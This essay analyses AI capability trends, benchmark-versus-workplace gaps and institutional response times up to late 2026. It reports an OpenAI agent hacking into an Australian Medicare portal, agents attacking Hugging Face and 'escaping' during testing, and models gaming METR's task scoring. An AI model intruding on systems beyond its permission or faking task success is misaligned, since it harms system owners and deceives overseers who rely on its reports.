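By AI Impacts' formula, with past progress of 6 points a year, o1-mini came about ten months early. Earlier record-holding models had improved by only about 3 points a year, and at that rate it came two years early. Either figure is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. That threshold suits bridges and ships better than AI, though. A jump of two years could badly surprise a legislature, and ten years of progress at 6 points a year would be about 60 points, more than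 the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

Measurement error could account for part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it. At the bottom of its interval, o1-mini gained only 3 points, which would be normal at the later pace. But o1 scored 142.7 three months later, and even the bottom of its interval is almost 11 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The record rose at about 26 points a year over those six months, compared with about 13 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5.

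It is harder to say whether the burst was a breakthrough or the scaling of a new input. The best comparison comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which made its reasoning model R1 by training an existing model, V3, further. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this raised the total training computation by about 18%. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, and their intervals do not overlap. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored only 3.5 points higher than the 70-billion version, though it is nearly six times as large. The new kind of training thus produced a larger gain with much less added computation. The comparison favors R1 somewhat, because R1 writes out its reasoning and so uses more computation on every answer.

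Training for reasoning was a breakthrough by the definition used here, because adding a similar amount of the old inputs would not have produced the gain. But most of the progress came later, as developers put more computation into the new method. The record rose another 10.4 points in the seven months between o1-mini and o3. A forecaster who had seen only o1-mini would have known that something had changed, but not how far the new method would go.

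"Reasoning" is also a loose name for several changes that happened together. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), developers began using more reinforcement learning, using more inference compute, and having models write out their reasoning in the same few months, so the effects cannot be separated in the data. Epoch AI compared eight growth curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Several curves with smoothly accelerating growth did nearly as well.

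Progress on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, had not sped up. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not trained them for these conditions. This is weak evidence because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. Still, the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so progress in other kinds of work may not have changed pace in 2024.

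### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows a different pattern over the same months. These results come from METR's first set of tasks, as Epoch AI reproduces them.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0–8 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9–34 minutes |
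| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12–41 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46–163 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 67–271 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 109–1,225 minutes |

The first reasoning models hardly stand out on METR's time-horizon measure. The horizon of o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, was only 3 or 4 minutes longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted a horizon of about 25 minutes. If there was a jump on this measure, it came with o3, the spring after o1-preview's release. But the intervals around METR's estimates are so wide that the data could easily hide a doubling or show one that didn't happen.

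Estimates of the doubling time have shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He warned that o3 could have caused a one-time bump, after which progress would return to near the old rate. The next models made that less likely. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because METR's revised task set gave a faster trend and partly because newer models had followed that trend.

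METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks on which the model often fails, and the best models now complete most of the tasks METR has. Their estimated horizons therefore depend on a handful of very long tasks, or on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest ones. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already imprecise, with the top of its interval 11 times the bottom, compared with 4 times for GPT-4. Globaia reports a horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers readings above 16 hours less reliable. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR has to time skilled people on each one, and a week-long task takes a week of someone's work each time.

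A jump in 2026 could therefore have gone unseen on this measure.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The most abrupt rise of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to explore unfamiliar environments, work out how they behave, and decide what to aim for. People can solve all of the environments. When ARC Prize released the test in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

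On the ECI, Claude Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.6 by about as much as the trend predicts, even though the two models differed sixtyfold on the other measure. Opus 5 came out five and a half months after Opus 4.6 and scored 6.6 points higher, while the trend of 14 points a year predicts a gain of 6.5.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a second score on the same test, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, passes on its actions, and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It obtained 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

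So changing the software raised the score by 37 points on the day of release, more than all the progress between March and July. Memory matters in a long game because a player who forgets a rule has to discover it again. ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models, since comparing 99.9% with March's 0.5% would mix improvements in the model with improvements in the software. Customers can also use good memory software with GPT-6 Astra, though, so 62.7% may understate what the product can do.

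### How a measure can create a jump

Steady improvement in a model can appear as a sudden rise in its test scores. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). A model that is right 99% of the time per step will complete it 61% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will complete it 95% of the time.

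The next table follows a model whose error rate halves every year, which is as regular as progress can be.

| Year | Errors per step | 50-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 86% |

Tests of the model in years 0 and 3 would show a leap from nearly nothing to more than half, even though its success rate on single steps rose only modestly, from 90% to about 99%.

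This could explain much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, but probably not all of it. If its scores behaved like the success rates in this example, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would require the error rate to fall about 11-fold, however many steps a game has. The error rate would have halved three and a half times between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every two months. Under the same assumptions, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, and recent estimates put the doubling time of the time horizon at about four months. So progress on ARC-AGI-3 would still have been about twice as fast as the trend. The calculation is rough, since a player can recover from many mistakes in a game.

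Researchers had a similar dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, collected tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance while the largest suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' results. Some people worried that a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

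Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave no credit for nearly right answers. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time will get the whole sum right only 3% of the time, but at 90% per digit it will succeed 59% of the time. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for the same kind of arithmetic, scores rose smoothly instead of suddenly.

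Both sides had a point, because they were mostly answering different questions. Schaeffer's team explained why the curves looked abrupt. But smooth progress can still have sudden effects, because a customer needs the right total and a criminal needs a program that works, and an almost correct answer helps neither of them. To predict such a change, a forecaster needs a finer measure than the final score. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile. Rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aeroplanes, so anyone following both could have predicted that the speed record would jump once a rocket could cross the ocean.

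A finer measure helps only if someone chooses it before the jump, and no scale of general ability is neutral. *General capability* notes that "benchmarks are substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that what models can do influences which tests people write and use. It says this could affect results such as the acceleration of 2024. DeepSeek's pair of models is somewhat reassuring, because both were tested on the same scale only weeks apart.

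### How forecasts of walls and leaps fared

The commentators who said in autumn 2024 that AI had hit a wall were looking at models that were improving slowly. GPT-4.5, a large model that disappointed people the following February, scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning but 6 points below the trend for reasoning models. Models without reasoning were still improving, but reasoning models had overtaken them. GPT-5 was also poorly received, but its score of 150.0 is almost exactly on the reasoning trend for its release date. Epoch AI drew both trend lines afterwards from data that included these models, so the match is less impressive than a successful forecast would be.

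Forecasts of a leap have also failed. Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. But time horizons passed eight hours by April 2026 at the latest, no more than eight months after that August date.

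By then other forecasters were moving their dates earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that AI agents had improved at programming faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Such large revisions after a few months of data suggest that the forecasts depend heavily on the latest models.

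Extending the trend could also have led to a large error. The line for non-reasoning models, extended to November 2026, would have predicted an ECI of about 146, but the record was 174. The initial jump accounts for about 5 of the missing 28 points and the steeper slope afterwards for about 17. The remaining 6 are there because Claude Fable 5.2 is above the newer line. The change of slope added more to the error than the jump did, and it was harder to see at the time because it takes several models to establish a slope.

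Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached that standard.

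The institute surveyed a newer panel in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has since acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Experts who underestimated test scores could still be right about when AGI will arrive if models that do very well on tests do much worse in those jobs.

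## Whether test scores carry over to real work

Both disputes depend partly on how well test scores predict what a model can do at work. If the scores overstate its usefulness, users may notice little improvement even as scores rise, and institutions have more time before AI changes most jobs.

Users' impressions differ. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, grants that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but calls it a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, reports that he gave Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions for a blog post, and in minutes it did research, charts and layouts that would have taken him hours. It also caught a mistake in his arithmetic. These are two people doing different work, so the companies' own records are a better guide.

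### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks its researchers had given to AI agents. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

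Naam compares the real time horizons with what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Extending that rule to newer models gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots the real figures by a factor of more than 100.

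Part of the gap comes from how people timed the tasks. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that METR counts as ten hours could therefore take one hour for an OpenAI researcher who does such work every week. If experts were a full ten times faster, the remaining gap would be only threefold or fourfold. Ten is the upper limit, though, and nobody has timed the same people on both kinds of task.

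The success rate matters almost as much. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complained in May that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success, which is little evidence of reliable performance. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of the best public models early in 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. Naam avoids this problem by comparing only 80% horizons with each other.

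A short horizon does not limit how large a project AI can help with. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google says its Argon agents are helping to translate programs of more than 800,000 lines into another programming language. People can divide such a translation into thousands of small pieces and test each one. A research project is harder to divide because its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

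### What OpenAI's agents complete

The September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company judged success. An AI classifier examined each session and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may favour tasks with a clear result. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a researcher had intervened at least once.

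The November update, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), covers tasks agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are narrow tasks, so they overlap.

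| Kind of work | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

A single average hides most of this variation between tasks. A team that mainly watches training runs could trust the agents to work alone for much of the day, while a team that writes the serving code would have to redo most of the agents' work.

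### More agent work than extra progress

Between May and October, the amount of work done by an OpenAI researcher's agents rose about 11-fold, from about half an eight-hour day's work per day to 5.7 such days' work. Progress on tests has sped up far less. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

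The comparison is loose, because the two estimates cover different periods and work done in October may only improve a model released next year. But some shortfall is to be expected. If a project takes 100 days and agents can do 60 days of that work in six, people still need 40 days for the rest. The project then takes 46 days, which is only 2.2 times as fast, even though the agents do their part ten times as fast. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

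Coming up with good ideas is one of those tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to check closely.

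The same researchers still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 28 of them, and 27 said they would rather work with its latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

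Karthik Tadepalli's formula, in which research speed depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, can turn those answers into a speed-up. Losing 40% of its labour would cut a team's pace to 76% of its original level, and losing 30% of its compute would cut it to 85%. If the agents are worth what the staff would trade for them, they make research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That is well below the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that the AI Futures Project inferred for Anthropic. People answer hypothetical questions carelessly, and a team's needs may not follow the formula, but the staff at least took account of the work that agents cannot do.

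OpenAI also has evidence from behavior rather than opinion. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into technical trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents had apparently taken over part of somebody's job, and it was one of the tasks the table shows them doing well.

Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI is automating some components. METR's estimate for Anthropic may still be right, since the companies and their models differ. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on well-specified tests. If scores on those tests overstate what the models can do at work, then METR's estimate, the clearest evidence that AI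 is speeding up its own development, overstates the speed-up too.

### Why a job can be harder than a test

Most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). At work, one task often depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Test designers and developers doing reinforcement learning both avoid such tasks because a computer cannot mark them. Models therefore get the most practice at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks use.

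AI can improve quickly in fields where its work is easy to check, such as mathematics. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with a proof written in Lean. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean can check every version of the proof, but no comparable tool can check a hospital's reorganisation plan.

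Ease of checking doesn't fully explain where agents succeed, however. OpenAI's agents succeed more often at communication, which is hard to grade, than at work on serving code, which engineers can test. They probably fail more often at serving code because it has to fit a large system full of unwritten assumptions, which a programmer who has worked on that system for two years knows. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this kind of knowledge to slow the adoption of AI, and here it also lowers the measured success of firms that have adopted AI.

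Unclear requests have a large effect on measures that demand high success. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can reach no more than 80%, however short the tasks are. This is why Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Test designers should remove impossible questions, and usually do.

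Someone also has to review the work. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, delegating saves time only when

c < p × T

At OpenAI's October rate of 46%, an agent saves time on a three-hour task if checking its work takes less than about 83 minutes. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore be well worth using when failures are easy to spot, but it may be useless when checking an analysis means repeating it.

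Rare errors can cancel the saving. With a half-hour check, the agent in this example saves an average of 53 minutes per task. But if one task in 100 contains an error that the reviewer misses, and repairing the damage takes 100 hours, such errors add an average of an hour per task, which is more than the agent saves. Most benchmarks count that error as a single wrong answer.

Test scores can also include successes that an employer would reject, because a model may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on its tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

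### A limit set by missing information

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical account of what missing context does. Let X be the request and Y the output that the person wants. The reliability ceiling of the task is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the request removes. For example, if a manager is equally likely to want any of four versions of a report, the uncertainty is two bits. A request that rules out two versions removes one of those two bits, so the ceiling is 0.5. A larger model has the same ceiling, because its only input is the request, and processing can't add information that the request doesn't contain.

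Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The first part, δ_r, is missing information that someone could supply, such as the company's files or the manager's usual preferences. The second, δ_u, is uncertainty that no document could settle, because the right answer depends on taste. Arithmetic and fully specified programming have neither. Medical diagnosis has δ_r, since more tests would help, and creative writing has δ_u.

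Errors can also accumulate in long outputs, because a model builds each new token on the ones it has already written. Majumdar finds that the accumulated error has an upper bound when each part of the output depends mainly on nearby parts, as is often the case with code. When every part depends on distant ones, as in a long essay, the error has a lower bound instead. A reliable checker that corrects the text at intervals reduces this error. This fits AI's success with Lean, and it suggests that firms may gain more from better checks than from a slightly better model.

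Majumdar's theory also differs from the Chinchilla formula in how it combines the errors from limited model size and limited data. The Chinchilla formula adds them, so reducing either one always lowers the loss a little. In Majumdar's theory, the larger error sets the loss, and reducing the other does almost nothing. The minimum loss, which remains however small both errors get, comes from information missing from the input.

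As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models now score about the same. The top scores on these mathematics tests are nearly perfect, but on most writing tests the best models have bunched together well below the maximum. The bunching could reflect a ceiling, but it could also mean that developers have put little effort into writing or that human graders disagree with each other.

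The ceiling also doesn't limit how often people will be satisfied. A reader might be happy with any of a hundred good stories, even though nobody could have predicted which one the model would write. Majumdar recognises this for programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests. A new employee given only the manager's one-line request would face the same ceiling as the model, but does better by asking questions, reading old reports and remembering last month's complaint. Much of the gap between tests and work may therefore close as firms connect models to their records, which takes time but doesn't require a breakthrough.

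### Whether real work is catching up

Horizons at work can be much shorter than horizons on tests and still grow fast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons at work double every four months, they trail the tests by about 20 months. Naam accepts that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His case depends on the further claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

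OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. In October, agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had completed tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete at that modest success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two figures, with each figure placed at the middle of its range of task lengths, gives these horizons.

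| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

Over the same seven months, doubling every four months would have produced 3.4-fold growth. The faster benchmark trend that METR (2026) reported in January, doubling every 89 days, would have produced about fivefold growth. At 50% success, then, progress on real work at OpenAI was somewhat slower than on the tests, and at 80% there was almost none.

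The 80% row is much less reliable, because it lies far outside the two ranges used to draw the curve. If the curve had stayed equally steep from March to October, horizons at every success rate would have grown about fourfold, in line with the forecasts. Naam's conclusion about growth therefore depends on whether failures on short tasks really are so persistent. They would be if unclear requests and broken tools cause them, since even a more capable agent can't complete an impossible task. The 80% figure would then reflect OpenAI's working conditions more than its models' abilities.

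The mix of tasks was also changing, and OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well and stopped giving them the others, which would make progress look faster than it was. Or they may have started delegating harder tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower.

Data on real work also lag behind the newest models. OpenAI's figures end in October, but it published them on 18 November, the same day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The lag is shorter inside the company than elsewhere, because its researchers can use models before their release. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth.

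Past forecasts give some reason not to rely too heavily on the current gap. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that he, superforecasters, the public and AI researchers had mostly expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Naam criticises a chart in which Todd estimated that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even if Todd is right that most forecasts were too low, he could be wrong about the length of real tasks.

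Giving each new model the same set of real assignments would show how much of any improvement comes from better agents rather than easier requests. METR has been trying to make its benchmarks more like messy real work, according to Naam, and published a new report on this the day his analysis appeared. If the length of the messier tasks that models can complete doubles as quickly as it does on the old benchmarks, then performance on real work is only lagging behind test scores.

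Such a delay, like slow adoption, helps institutions cope with layoffs more than with attackers. An employer that wants to replace an accountant needs an AI system that is right nearly every time and understands the firm's unwritten habits. A criminal trying to break into a computer network needs neither, because the software can check whether an attack worked and try again, and 99 failures may do the attacker almost no harm. Test scores may therefore make AI's takeover of office jobs look closer than it is, while being a fairly accurate guide to how soon AI can help with a cyberattack.

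## How fast institutions have responded to AI

Even if AI changes real work more slowly than test scores suggest, the extra time helps only if institutions use it. Legislatures, courts and universities have had about four years to respond to ChatGPT and its successors, so there is now a record of what they did and when.

Each response can be divided into four intervals: from an event to when someone able to act learns of it, from then to a decision, from the decision to legal force, and from legal force to enforcement. Delays in each interval need a different remedy. Passing laws faster, for example, doesn't help when nobody has reported the incident, or protect anyone until the laws apply.

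### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

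| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
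| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

News of an OpenAI agent's Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the government knew nothing about it for 84 of those days. OpenAI may not have known either for the first 54. It found the breach in a review of old agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. Its delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse because it already had the incident on record. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Better government monitoring could have shortened the delay without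 any help from OpenAI.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. If OpenAI had faced these deadlines from 12 August, Australia would have heard 14 days sooner under California's and 26 days sooner under New York's, but the first 54 days would have passed anyway. Both laws also serve the states that wrote them, and they might not cover a breach this small. The agent reached internal file names and total figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

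Australia could also act without waiting for a new law. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Jose and Thomas, said policymakers should first enforce the existing laws that make unauthorised intrusion a crime. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government had set up a taskforce by the day of the announcement. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

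### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its history is among the best documented. Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the date of Parliament's position comes from the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

| Date | Step | Full months since proposal | Leading language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 0 | GPT-3 |
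| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | 19 | GPT-3.5, newly released in ChatGPT |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 25 | GPT-4 |
| 9 December 2023 | The two reach a political agreement | 31 | GPT-4 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval | 37 | GPT-4 and close rivals |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
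| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | o3, with GPT-5 days away |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems apply | 79 | Unknown |

Some of the early delay was procedural and had nothing to do with AI. Parliament took until December 2021 to decide which two committees would lead the work, and the two first discussed the proposal together in late January 2022, nine months after the Commission published it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Historic Timeline*).

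ChatGPT then appeared in the same week as the Council's position. The Commission's draft had not defined general-purpose AI, so negotiators had to write duties for it while they bargained over the rest of the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the resulting duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do, respect copyright, and publish a summary of its training material. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm must also test those models for misuse, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents.

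The negotiators did this rewriting fairly quickly. They reached a political agreement about a year after ChatGPT came out. The duties applied 32 months after its release, and the Commission could enforce them after 44 months. These intervals are a better measure of the response to modern chatbots than the 63 months since the original proposal, which concerned a different set of products.

AI kept changing after lawmakers finished the EU's AI Act. The first reasoning models appeared six weeks after the act entered into force. Under the act, a model counts as a large-scale risk by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This test made most sense when most gains came from bigger training runs. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the threshold. The Commission can still put a model below the threshold in the stricter class, so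 the rule has become less precise but not useless. Between the political agreement on the act and the start of enforcement, METR's time horizon for the leading models rose roughly 200-fold, from about 5 minutes to about 17 hours, though the 17-hour estimate is uncertain.

### The first months of EU enforcement

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

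The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked developers how they keep their models secure and monitor their use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material, a duty that had begun to apply a year earlier.

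The response to escaping agents has been slower. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents in October. On 4 December, nearly five months after the attack, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

The case may also depend on whether the act covers models still in testing, which lawmakers had little reason to consider in 2023. The agents were still being tested when they escaped, and some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the companies challenge that reading, judges will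 have to settle it, which would lengthen the delay.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The act's strictest product rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers were to start following most of these rules on 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

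The Council of the EU's stated reasons were that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise them. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 to explain which systems count as high-risk. The trade publication Forkast reports that by June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities.

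Politics also contributed to the postponement. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* carries the Council's announcement, in which a minister from Cyprus called the amendment a step towards a more competitive Europe. The Council describes the amendment as part of a wider campaign to reduce the burden on business. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from unfinished preparation and how much from a preference for lighter rules.

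The EU changed the deadline for its high-risk rules much faster than it had written the law. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would otherwise have applied.

The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. This was one of the fastest binding responses to AI anywhere. Governments and Parliament agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and it applied from 2 December, less than seven months later. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban was narrow, and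 legislators could add it to a bill already in progress. They also accepted some uncertainty, since the Commission was still collecting comments on its guidelines when the ban took effect, whereas they had treated missing guidance as a reason to delay the high-risk rules.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful AI models. California and New York signed theirs in late 2025, and Illinois followed with a bill modelled on both (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

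| Law | Signed | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
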